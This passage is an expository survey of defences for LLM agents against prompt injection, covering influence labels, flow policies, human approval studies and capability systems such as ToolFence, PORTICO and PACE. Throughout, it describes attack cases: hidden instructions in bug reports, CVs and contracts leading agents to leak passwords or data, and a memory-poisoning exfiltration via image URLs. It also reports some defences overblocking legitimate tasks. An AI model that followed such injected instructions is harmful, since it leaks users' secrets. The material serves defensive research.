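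Sightline runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output. It records how strongly the output attends to each input in every attention head (an 8-billion-parameter model has over a thousand). Models attend to many things they don't use, so Xu and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on examples in which other models had judged whether the input affected the output. The classifier scores each input, and Sightline removes the labels of inputs that score below a threshold.

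The designer sets the threshold using a method called conformal prediction. From each of n independent groups of example calls, the designer draws one input known to have affected the output. To miss at most a share α of such inputs, the designer sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest, where k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. With 999 groups and α = 1%, this is the tenth-lowest score. A new influential input from the same population then has at most a 1% chance of scoring below it.

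With a 1% threshold, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels on ordinary programs, depending on the model. Each check took less than about a fifth of a second. An open model can also do the reading for a closed one whose attention is inaccessible, with little loss of accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also tested Sightline on a small agent under attack in AgentDojo, using 120 tool-call steps from 106 runs. Set to miss at most 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep, with a miss rate of 3.9% per run. The best of seven other methods removed 38.3%. All 34 calls that carried out an attack kept their untrusted labels, so a policy that blocks consequential actions with such labels would have stopped them all.

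These are the best figures so far for removing labels without generating the output again, but they come from a small test. With no failures in 34 attempts, the true failure rate could still be about 8%. The attacks also came from a standard benchmark, so they weren't designed to evade Sightline. Its guarantee holds on average for new calls that resemble the examples used to set the threshold, and an attacker can write something that doesn't resemble them. Xu and colleagues prove that changing an input can reverse the output even when that input receives almost no attention. They found no such case in their data, but they didn't examine text written to produce one.

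An estimated label thus gives the agent back some of its permissions, but it replaces a guarantee with an error rate. Under the conservative rule, a designer can say that no untrusted text influenced a call labelled trusted, provided the original labels were right, whereas with Sightline this is only probably true. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid the error rate by accepting lower-quality answers, which seems better when the agent can do the task without the untrusted text. When it can't, an error rate of a few per cent may be acceptable for fixing typos in a file that someone will review, but it is much harder to accept for payments, especially if the attacker can keep trying.

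### Labels that measure how much influence passed

All of these methods make a yes-or-no decision about each input or call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels, which would record how much information an output carries about each of its inputs. A policy could then allow slight influence from a stranger's report and intervene only when the report is the main influence.

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) built such a measure in *GIF*. In their example, an agent that screens job applicants is told to require five years of Python and machine-learning experience. One applicant has two years of JavaScript, but the CV includes an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. The researchers estimate that 82 bits of information flowed into the recommendation from the injected instruction, 27 from the hiring criteria and 16 from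 the rest of the text.

These numbers come from considering small random changes to the vectors that represent a passage inside the model and measuring how far the probabilities of the next word would move. For changes of variance σ², the flow is at most about ½ log det(I + σ²M), where I is the identity matrix and M describes how sensitive the next-word probabilities are to the passage. The bound has a computer-checked proof, but it applies only to small changes around one particular prompt.

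That limitation matters when the model is very sure of its output. If a report has made the agent almost certain to open `.env`, small changes to the report will barely alter the probability, so the measured flow can be close to zero even though the report caused the agent to open the file. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens and observed it in practice. They measured how well each method ranked influential inputs above irrelevant ones for the fifth of outputs about which the models were most confident. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, Sightline scored 91–96, and the better of two versions of GIF scored 63–75.

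Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect detection in their own tests on injection attacks and privacy leaks. Their results don't necessarily conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, who ran their comparison on ordinary program calls with their own implementation of GIF. Still, a low GIF reading is weak evidence that a text was harmless.

Even with an accurate number of bits, the designer would still have to decide how many are too many, since a single bit can determine whether the agent makes a payment. Costa and colleagues use a cruder measure that doesn't depend on estimation. Their label also records the type of the data. If a separate model without tools reads the report and can answer only yes or no, at most one bit of the stranger's influence reaches the agent, however persuasive the report is. The designer can then decide whether one bit is acceptable for a given action.

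### Keeping labels on text saved to memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions, so if the label on untrusted text disappears when a session ends, an attacker can easily get around it by planting instructions in those notes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's app for macOS in which a hostile document or website planted instructions in the app's "Memories" feature. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by including them in the address of an invisible image. In those conversations, the instructions looked like the user's own saved preferences, and the original document or website no longer had to be in the context.

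The conservative rule covers this in principle, because anything a tool writes to storage takes the label of the call. In practice, the memory system has to save the label with the text, and the agent's software has to join that label to the context label when it retrieves the note.

Cai and colleagues illustrate why a tracking system needs to keep its labels between sessions. On the first day, an agent saves a note containing a confidential forecast that a project's revenue will reach $84.6 million. On the fourth day, a new session retrieves the note and puts the figure in an operations report. A system that monitors only the second session would detect nothing wrong, because the agent is reading its own notes. NeuroTaint saves its labels with the note, so it can connect the report to the original document.

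Few systems seem good at tracking how untrusted text influences later actions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, lists the history of stored memories among the open problems. It also distinguishes influence from support, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it.

Persistent labels also make label creep last longer. If an agent loads its whole memory at the start of each session, one note derived from a stranger's bug report will make every future session untrusted from the first step. Keeping such notes in a separate store and loading them only when a task needs them would limit how many sessions are affected.

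## Deciding which actions to block once the context is untrusted

Once a proposed tool call has a label, the agent's software can run the call, refuse it or ask a person to approve it. Two short rules cover most cases. The harder questions are which tools each rule should apply to and how much protection a person's approval adds.

### Two basic policies

Costa and colleagues set out two policies, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Suppose the choice of tool has label ℓ₀ and the arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ.

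1. Trusted action: a consequential call may run only if the integrity part of ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ is "trusted".
2. Permitted flow: a call that sends data to a set of recipients R may run only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people allowed to read the data.

A call fails the first test if any of its arguments is untrusted. For `post_comment`, R is everyone, so only public data passes the second test. The table shows what each policy does in four situations, assuming that posting a comment counts as a consequential action.

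| Situation | Trusted action alone | Permitted flow alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the agent alter the build configuration | blocks | allows | blocks |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent post the passwords | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent post false advice | blocks | allows | blocks |
| With no attacker involved, the agent posts a private file by mistake | allows | blocks | blocks |

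Permitted flow alone doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits the damage, because a hijacked agent still can't send data to people who aren't allowed to read it. Trusted action alone lets the agent release any secret when the context is trusted. Costa and colleagues presume that such a release is intentional, which seems generous because they also acknowledge that models make mistakes when all their data is trusted.

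Requiring both policies closes these gaps, but the triage agent could then never reply to a stranger's report without help. Kolluri and colleagues therefore let a tool that sends data out run if it satisfies either policy. In Microsoft's example, a policy for posting in a Teams channel allows the post if the context is trusted. Otherwise it looks up the channel's current members and allows the post if all of them may read the content. If some may not, it asks the user and names the people who would gain access. Requiring only one policy still prevents an attacker from obtaining the passwords, but it allows the false advice and the accidental leak.

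### A policy for the triage agent

Suppose the maintainers treat `write_file` as consequential. They also treat `write_file` and `post_comment` as sending data to the public, because anyone can read the project's files and comments. They block any call from an untrusted context that would publish private data, and review any other call that fails a check.

| Context label | `read_issue` | `read_file` | `write_file` | `post_comment` |
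|---|---|---|---|---|
| (trusted, public) | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| (untrusted, public) | allow | allow | ask | allow |
| (trusted, private) | allow | allow | ask | ask |
| (untrusted, private) | allow | allow | block | block |

The reading tools stay available throughout because they change nothing and send nothing to outsiders. A stranger can influence which private file the agent opens, but opening it moves the agent to the bottom row, where neither of the other tools can send the file's contents out. A tool that fetched arbitrary web pages would need stricter treatment because the address it requests can carry data out. Microsoft suggests allowing a read-only tool to contact outside parties only when all its arguments are public.

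### The attack in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft configures the triage agent slightly differently. Setting `accepts_untrusted=False` on `write_file` blocks that tool in an untrusted context, and setting `max_allowed_confidentiality="public"` on `post_comment` blocks posting from a private one. With `approval_on_violation=True`, the framework asks the user for approval instead of refusing the call outright. In the case of the hostile bug report, the agent can read both the report and `.env`, which leaves the context (untrusted, private). According to Microsoft, when the model then calls `post_comment` with the passwords, the framework stops the call and shows the user a prompt that names the tool and the label responsible. The framework would have stopped `write_file` in the same way if the footer had instead contained an instruction to change the build configuration.

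The choice between asking and refusing applies to the whole agent, so this configuration can't mix "ask" and "block" as the table does. It also needs a confidentiality limit on `write_file`. Without one, an agent that has read only trusted text could copy private data into a public file without asking anyone.

The example's `read_file` causes a more frequent nuisance by labelling every file private, including source code that anyone can download. The agent has this tool to quote code in its replies, so each of those replies needs approval. Labelling only `.env` and similar files as private would avoid most of these approval requests. Developers can look for such problems before turning enforcement on by using Microsoft's dry-run mode, which tracks the labels without blocking anything. Microsoft suggests checking the audit log to see which calls enforcement would have stopped.

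The confidentiality check does not stop the false advice. A footer could tell the agent to reply that the build failure has a known fix and give a command that installs the attacker's software. The reply contains nothing private, so it passes the check and appears under the project's name, where other users may well trust it. At one point, Microsoft's announcement describes the framework as refusing `post_comment` while any untrusted content is in scope, but the configuration it prints has only the confidentiality limit. A developer could add `accepts_untrusted=False` to `post_comment`, but would then have to approve every reply to a stranger.

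Neither policy checks the agent's final answer to its user, because Costa and colleagues treat such answers as inconsequential by default. A hostile report could therefore lead the agent to tell a maintainer that a serious bug is harmless. Costa and colleagues note that a designer can also check answers where this matters.

### Judging each argument separately

These rules allow or block a tool call as a whole, although its arguments carry different risks. For a tool such as `send_message(recipient, message)`, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted context for the decision to send and the choice of recipient, while letting the message depend on untrusted text such as web search results. An attacker could then influence what the message says but not redirect it to a stranger.

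*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) generalises this in a system called PACT. Each tool has a contract that gives every argument a role. External data can fill arguments that only supply content, but not those that carry authority, such as targets, commands and credentials. A web page may therefore supply the body of an email but not its recipient, and a retrieved document may inform a report but not a shell command.

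A call can be harmful even if each argument looks acceptable by itself. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, gives the example of an error log that triggers a second write to a live system. Context-to-Execution Integrity, or CXI, makes three checks before a call runs:

- Field authority covers arguments that select or direct the action, such as the tool, the file path or the recipient. Untrusted text can supply such a value only through a "typed release", in which trusted code validates a narrow value for one named argument.
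- Effect authority covers content that changes how something behaves, such as a code patch, a database query or a shell command. The effect must exactly match one that the policy's validator has authorised.
- Invocation authority covers whether the action should happen at all, and whether it may happen again. The call has to use up a permit for that action.

All three must refer to the same fully specified action, so an attacker can't reuse an authorisation for one call in another.

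For the triage agent, trusted code could check that a path mentioned in a bug report exists in the project and release it for use only as the `path` argument of `write_file`. The released path still couldn't select a tool or mark a change as approved. The `body` argument is harder to release. Changing a source file alters what the program does, so the gate would need authorisation for that particular change. The agent could quote the pasted error message in a comment as "opaque data", meaning text that carries no authority. The text no longer qualifies as opaque data if it can trigger an action, for example through a bot that runs commands found in comments. Any later agent that reads the comment must treat it as untrusted again.

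In 400 test runs on code repositories, agents under CXI completed 231 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no case in which untrusted text gained authority over a field, an effect or an invocation. This is encouraging, but the gate is reliable only if the policy classifies every argument correctly, the validators are sound, and the record of influences on each argument is complete.

A complete record is the hardest of these to get. CXI tracks influence as well as wording, so the tool name `write_file` counts as untrusted if a stranger's text led the model to choose it, even though the name comes from a trusted list. Once the model has read the report, the conservative rule labels every argument it writes as untrusted, so field-level rules allow little more than whole-call rules. Field-level rules allow more if the software has kept the report out of the model's context or can estimate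 which arguments the report influenced. They don't prevent false advice, because these designs allow untrusted text in the body of a message.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers who don't want to label data can apply a coarser rule to the session as a whole. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
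- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of three abilities in one session: processing untrusted inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three and can't move to a fresh context, the agent has to work under supervision, such as human approval. For example, a travel assistant that processes untrusted inputs and has access to private data needs confirmation for every booking. A research assistant that processes untrusted inputs and can communicate externally browses without the user's logged-in accounts. An internal coding agent that can access sensitive systems and change state sees only data from approved authors.

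Meta's rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but its third property includes changing state, so it also covers sabotage. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this addition but objected that Meta's diagram marked each pair of properties as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do damage without access to private data. An exception for that pair would make the rule less simple.

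Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only where nothing important is at stake, such as a sandbox isolated from live systems. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers most of the objection. An agent that can edit a project's source code has access to a sensitive system, so the triage agent has all three properties and needs supervision even if it never opens `.env`. But the rule now depends on someone deciding which systems are sensitive. They may not count a public comment thread, although false advice posted there could harm the project's users. Meta acknowledges that the rule is not enough to prevent less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's response.

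An agent can also change configuration during a session. It could start with A and C, browsing the internet, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. Moving from the second row of the triage agent's table to the fourth has much the same effect, but the table's restrictions depend on what the agent has read, while those in Meta's Rule of Two depend on what it is able to do. Under Meta's rule, an agent that could open private files would need supervision even if it hadn't opened any.

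### Restrictions switched on in advance

The table's restrictions take effect only when the agent reads something that triggers them. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent has an experimental version of this, which users enable with the setting `FIDES_IFC`. According to Microsoft, it so far applies built-in policies only to selected tools from GitHub's server, and shows a dialog when a call violates one.

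By contrast, the user or an administrator turns on ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode before any untrusted text arrives. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February as a setting for a small group of high-risk users, such as executives and security teams, and a June update extended it to personal accounts. In this mode, web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also disables deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and blocks network access for code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor.

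These restrictions address only the last stage of data theft. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, warns that a stored web page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection and make an answer wrong. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In managed workspaces, administrators choose which connected apps remain available, and OpenAI recommends against enabling an app's write actions unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. An administrator who follows this advice applies the permitted-flow policy by hand, once per app, instead of having software apply it to each call.

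Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approved of the design because its mechanisms are deterministic and don't rely on an AI system that an attacker might subvert. Willison also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

Lockdown Mode needs no labels, so a mislabelled file can't defeat it. But the user loses live browsing even in conversations that involve nothing private, and has to know in advance which conversations are risky. Users with personal accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat, and probably will when it gets in the way, which may be just when the chat depends on outside content. Copilot's feature doesn't restrict the agent until there is a reason to, but its protection is only as complete as its labels and its coverage of tools. For somebody who handles sensitive documents and rarely needs the web, Lockdown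 Mode looks safer. It would suit the triage agent badly, because all its tasks begin with a stranger's text.

### How often to ask a person

Many agents ask for approval before consequential actions, whatever they have read. With labels, the software can ask only when a call fails a policy check. Kolluri and colleagues measure the reduction in approvals by counting the calls that fail this check in the tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo's simulated tasks, basic label tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the share of tasks completed. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, takes the labels and policies into account when planning and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. These figures come from runs without attacks and assume that a person would approve each request, so they don't measure whether the person would notice a bad one.

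PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text instead of approving each action it leads to. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential action. If the agent treats the email as untrusted, the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email, the agent treats it as trusted and carries out all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but the user has to read the email carefully, because endorsing it also authorises any hidden eleventh item they overlook. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer an equivalent for private data. Whether to reveal something depends on the situation, and they think approving the particular call captures that better.

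### How often people approve without checking

Approval helps only if people refuse dangerous requests, and one large study suggests that they usually don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used a coding agent without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

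The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result when announcing that an automated check would replace most of these prompts. Still, its usage data is consistent with the result. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, although this doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

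In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven. They may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers because the sessions were short, because each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, or because they were judging an overstepping assistant rather than a dangerous command.

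In Yan's other result, fewer prompts did not lead to more careful answers. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action.

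The reason is unclear. Participants who had written rules may have assumed the rules had already filtered out anything serious. Yan compared complete designs rather than individual features, and added some participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. But information-flow control also shows people fewer prompts after a policy has already decided some cases, so it could have the same problem.

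### What an approval prompt should show

Some approvals fail because the prompt doesn't give the user enough to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, approving a routine-looking prompt to run `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code the script contains.

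Labels can supply some of the missing information. Microsoft suggests showing where the untrusted data came from, what the call would share more widely, and with whom, though the prompt in its framework names only the tool and the label. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether the user could recover from the action. For the triage agent, a useful prompt would explain that the agent has read a report from an unknown account and is about to post a private file, `.env`, on a public page. It would also explain that deleting the comment later would not make the passwords secret again.

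Better wording of permission requests may not be enough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people didn't necessarily understand the permission requests they saw and paid less attention to repeated warnings. A designer can also change what the user approves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask once about a whole plan, and others that let the user edit a call before approving it. Editing could let a maintainer remove one sentence from a reply without rejecting the rest.

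People do seem to read plans. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though many of the plan rejections are probably about the work itself rather than security. The triage agent can't describe the fix in a plan before it reads the report, and a plan it writes afterwards may already include the attacker's instruction.

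If people refuse requests as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, it makes sense to block the most damaging calls outright, as in the bottom row of the triage agent's table. A maintainer who wants to publish a private file can still do it by hand. Similarly, to prevent data theft, the check in Claude Code's automatic mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

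## Granting and revoking capabilities during a task

The policies described so far start with a fixed set of tools and restrict them once the context becomes untrusted. A capability system instead grants the agent only the operations needed for the user's request, each on a stated resource, and revokes them when the agent no longer needs them. If a maintainer asks the triage agent to fix a typo in the README, the agent gets permission to edit only that file. It then cannot act on a footer about the build configuration, even if someone has mislabelled the report "trusted". Choosing which permissions to grant is difficult because the request is rarely enough to predict every step of the work.

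### How a capability differs from an allowed tool

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) illustrates the difference between a list of allowed tools and a capability with a payment tool, `send_money(recipient, amount)`. The list controls only whether the agent may call `send_money`. If the agent may call it, a hidden instruction can change the recipient and leave the amount the same. A capability fixes the recipient, the amount and the number of payments, so it blocks payments to anyone else and a second payment to the right person.

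Their system, also called ToolFence, ties each argument to a source in one of three ways:

- The value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- The value must come from a stated field in the output of a stated tool, such as the payee in a bill the user pointed to.
- The agent may choose the value freely, because the argument carries no authority.

The link to a tool's output is weaker than the link to the request, because whoever writes the bill chooses the payee. Even so, these links provide most of the protection. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0% in a test of Llama 3.3 with instructions planted in tool results and memory.

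A further test measured how many unauthorised calls got through as the capabilities became more specific. On banking tasks, 89% got through when a capability named only the tool. This fell to 85% when the capability also restricted the sources of arguments, to 45% when it also specified the stage of the work, and to 6% when it also limited the number of uses. The last two drops were large partly because the researchers had added many calls made at the wrong stage or repeated too often. All the remaining failures came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord", so checking where the value came from couldn't help.

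(CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, uses "capability" for tags attached to data, whereas here it means permission to act.)

### From the request to expiry

Suppose a maintainer asks the triage agent to fix a README typo described in report 212. A capability for the edit might go through these stages:

1. Before the agent opens the report, the software derives two capabilities from the request: read report 212, and write `README.md` once.
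2. If the agent passes the edit to a helper agent, the helper receives only the capability to write `README.md`.
3. When either agent proposes a call, the software compares the tool, the arguments and the remaining uses with the capability before running it.
4. The edit uses up the capability. If neither agent makes the edit, the capability expires at a deadline, or someone revokes it.

Deriving permissions before the agent reads a stranger's text prevents that text from shaping them. ToolFence uses a separate model call to translate the request into permissions. That model receives the request and a list of tools the operator has reviewed, but not the descriptions that outside servers supply. A poisoned description can therefore influence what the agent proposes, but it can't expand the agent's permissions.

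The agent holds only a handle, which is an opaque reference to a record the software keeps. A claim on a web page that the user has authorised a payment doesn't create a record. ToolFence also reserves a use before it runs a call, so two agents can't both take the last one. It returns the use only after confirming that the call did not happen.

### PORTICO: withdrawing access when the work is finished

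A coding agent often needs a file for one part of a task but keeps access to it until the whole task ends. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes PORTICO, a system that removes such leftover permissions. In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to an API file, and the change also affects a second file that handles serialization (converting data for storage or transfer). A written contract for the task lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request, what it may never have, and which events end a grant. The task then runs as follows:

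1. The agent starts with the API file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It asks for the serialization file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues handles for reading and editing it, which appear among the agent's options at the next step.
3. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
4. PORTICO removes the handles from the agent's options. If the agent tries an old one, PORTICO rejects the call before it has any effect.

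A grant can end only through a trusted event, such as a passing test that PORTICO itself launched, a change of phase reported by the workflow software, or a person's decision to revoke it. The model's statement that it has finished does not end the grant. The model also can't reopen a closed grant by requesting it again unless something like a new phase or a human approval justifies it.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never revoked them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. In six more cases, a model received a planted instruction to reuse an old permission to change a file, alter the repository's version-control data or contact a network address. PORTICO stopped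 all six, and the comparison version stopped none. These results confirm that the mechanism works, but they were nearly guaranteed for a system that deletes handles. They don't show how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission in ordinary use.

The tests also showed that these controls can keep an agent from completing its task. On 37 coding tasks that mostly needed extra files, an agent with only its initial permissions succeeded in 21% of runs. Letting it request more permissions raised this to 87%. With a fixed list of allowed tools, agents succeeded in 97% of runs but strayed outside the task's scope in 8%. Across 42 combinations of task and model on real open-source projects, the agent succeeded every time without revocation and 31 times with it. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended grants too early or offered no way to renew them, and to models that failed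 to ask for a new grant. The study did not measure how long the contracts take to write.

### DelegateGuard: revoking a grant and everything derived from it

Agents increasingly pass subtasks to other agents, and can pass on their permissions too. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises a confidential contract and hands the formatting to a worker agent. The contract contains a malicious clause with an instruction for the worker to send the restrictive terms to an outside address. The worker might follow the instruction, create another agent with broader access, or keep working after the user cancels the task.

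DelegateGuard represents a grant as ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩. Here h is the holder, p the purpose, L the labels of the data the holder may handle, O the permitted operations, S the permitted destinations, d the number of further levels of delegation, and r a mark showing whether someone has revoked it. An agent can derive a new grant, written with primes, only if p′ falls within p and

L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S, d′ < d.

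The formatting worker may therefore transform the text and send it back to the user, but no agent in the chain can let the worker send it to an outside address that the original grant didn't include. Revoking a grant disables every grant derived from it, directly or through other agents. This matters when work is queued, because a worker may start a job after the user has cancelled the task that created it.

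Tran-Truong and colleagues built 26 attacks that mostly stayed within the permissions an agent already had. DelegateGuard and a fixed list of permitted destinations each let three succeed. In ten other cases, DelegateGuard blocked every action that the fixed list allowed. Five of these involved a worker acting after cancellation, and five involved a worker sending the wrong data to a permitted destination.

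The three leaks came from a code-review task in which the agent had to post comments on a public page. Such leaks are hard to avoid because, according to a proposition in the paper, a monitor that ignores content and allows a harmless comment must also allow one that contains a secret if the holder, purpose, labels, operation and destination are the same. The worker declared its own labels in these tests, so it could omit the one for confidential material. Having the software track labels would prevent this. A monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped all 26 attacks but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, which involved sending confidential text to people entitled to see it.

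The scheme also depends on what the first grant includes. When the researchers added one outside address to that grant "for convenience", 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. The other 15 failed only because they relied on revoked grants.

### PACE's two checks before each call

PORTICO and DelegateGuard check whether the agent holds a permission, but not what led the agent to use it. PACE, which Li and colleagues built after showing the limits of reviewing skills in advance, checks both. Before each call, it locks the arguments and adds the call to a graph of how data has moved through earlier calls.

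The path check looks for a route through this graph from untrusted text, or from protected data such as a password, to an unsafe effect of the proposed call. If it finds one, PACE looks for the lowest-weight set of links to cut so that no route remains. It can cut only links that belong to the proposed call, since the earlier calls have already happened. In practice, it usually blocks the call.

The effect check works out what the call would do and compares this with the capabilities derived from the user's request. Those capabilities limit the purpose, resource, arguments, budget, duration and further delegation. Text generated by the model cannot create or widen a capability.

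The path check would probably block every reply the triage agent writes to a stranger's report, because each reply depends on the report. The effect check can distinguish an ordinary reply, which the maintainer asked for, from one containing the contents of `.env`.

Li and colleagues describe two configurations. The security proof applies to PACE-C, which requires a call to pass the effect check and leaves no untrusted route open. PACE-P, which they tested, can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it. It also allows some low-impact calls that the request did not authorise, as long as they are reversible, leave nothing behind and send nothing out. In some cases it repairs a call using a preset rule and runs it without repeating the final check.

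The looser version, PACE-P, is much more useful. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, the agent completed 77% without a defence, 14% with the path check alone and 67% with the full PACE-P. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks, the path check alone reduced completion from 67% to zero. PACE-C can't restore blocked calls, so it would probably complete few tasks too, though the researchers did not test it.

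PACE-P was tested on eight benchmarks with three families of models, which gave 79 comparisons with other defences. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62, tied for lowest in 14 and did worse in three. On AgentDojo, the most successful type of attack worked 0%, 5.1% and 8.1% of the time with the three models, compared with 48.0%, 99.8% and 100% without a defence. PACE-P's weakest result was a 30.8% attack success rate, with a GPT model on InjecAgent. A small adaptive search for attacks failed on all 30 of its targets.

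PACE-P reduced utility by at most 2.9 percentage points across the full benchmarks, but on the sampled AgentDyn tasks, completion fell from 67% to 33%. Li and colleagues wrote policies and tool descriptions for each benchmark before the final runs, and a developer would have to do similar work for a new set of tools. Still, the results are strong evidence that checking effects against the request stops most standard attacks. They are weaker evidence for the path check, since the effect check produced most of the security gains and the path check caused much of the lost utility.

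### Steps the request did not foresee

An agent asked to reply to an email and attach a specific file from a cloud drive may need to search the drive, even though the user didn't mention searching. If a website emails a login code and tells the agent to fetch it, the agent has to follow the website's instruction, which didn't come from the user, to complete the user's task. A system that refuses every unforeseen step fails at such tasks, but one that grants every permission the agent requests provides little protection.

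In ToolFence, either a separate judge model or the trusted program that runs the agent can approve an extension to the grant. When a call fails because no capability covers it, the software sends it to this reviewer as a proposal. If the reviewer approves, the software adds a capability that covers only those exact arguments and can be used a limited number of times. The agent must then submit the call again, and the software rechecks it. To avoid repeated reviews, ToolFence remembers the general form of an approved capability without the particular values.

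*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter rule that only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an effect. Other text can only inform the agent's reasoning. Permission for a single step may be narrower than permission for the task but never broader. AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive calls, sometimes with a model, but the estimate can only add restrictions. When a call falls outside the existing permissions, AIRGuard can ask the user, inspect a script, run the action in isolation or block it.

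The two systems block different amounts of legitimate work. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the completion of attack-free tasks by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points across four benchmarks. When ToolFence could not extend grants, task completion under attack in one Llama test fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence, while attack success barely changed.

AIRGuard's effect on harmless tasks varied more. On DTAP-150, which covers work in areas such as finance and law, agents completed 72% to 78% of harmless tasks, compared with 86% to 94% without a defence. A model judge considered AIRGuard clearly overprotective in 6% to 18% of these tasks. On AgentTrap, which tests malicious skills and helper files, completion fell by at most four percentage points, and attack success with GPT-5.3-codex fell from 63.7% to 9.9%. AIRGuard may have prevented some of these attacks by refusing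 ordinary steps. In one attack, it denied the agent access to a list of vendors, and the agent never produced the misleading ranking the attacker wanted, but the same refusal could have stopped an honest ranking.

ToolFence thus appears to interfere less, though the two teams used different tasks and models. However, an attacker may persuade its reviewer. On AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions over several records so that a harmful action looks like a necessary step, attacks still succeeded 20% to 38% of the time with three models. Li and colleagues partly blame ToolFence's reviewer for approving permissions that were too broad. AIRGuard's rule avoids that problem, but when it asks the user, the user may approve the request without reading it. A reasonable compromise would let a model approve additional read access but require a person's consent for payments, messages and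 deletions.

### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, which Google built into Chrome to limit the websites that the Gemini agent can use during a task. Browsers normally prevent a page from one origin (roughly, a website) from reading pages from another, but an agent that can read every open page could carry data between them.

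For each task, a gating function in Chrome decides which origins are relevant. The agent may only read some of them, and may also click and type on others. If a shopping page contains an advertisement from an unrelated site, Chrome doesn't show the advertisement to the model. The agent can propose new origins, but a separate model has to approve each one. That model receives only information about the proposed action and none of the web page's text. Chrome also lets the agent's model write only known public addresses, because an invented address could carry private data out.

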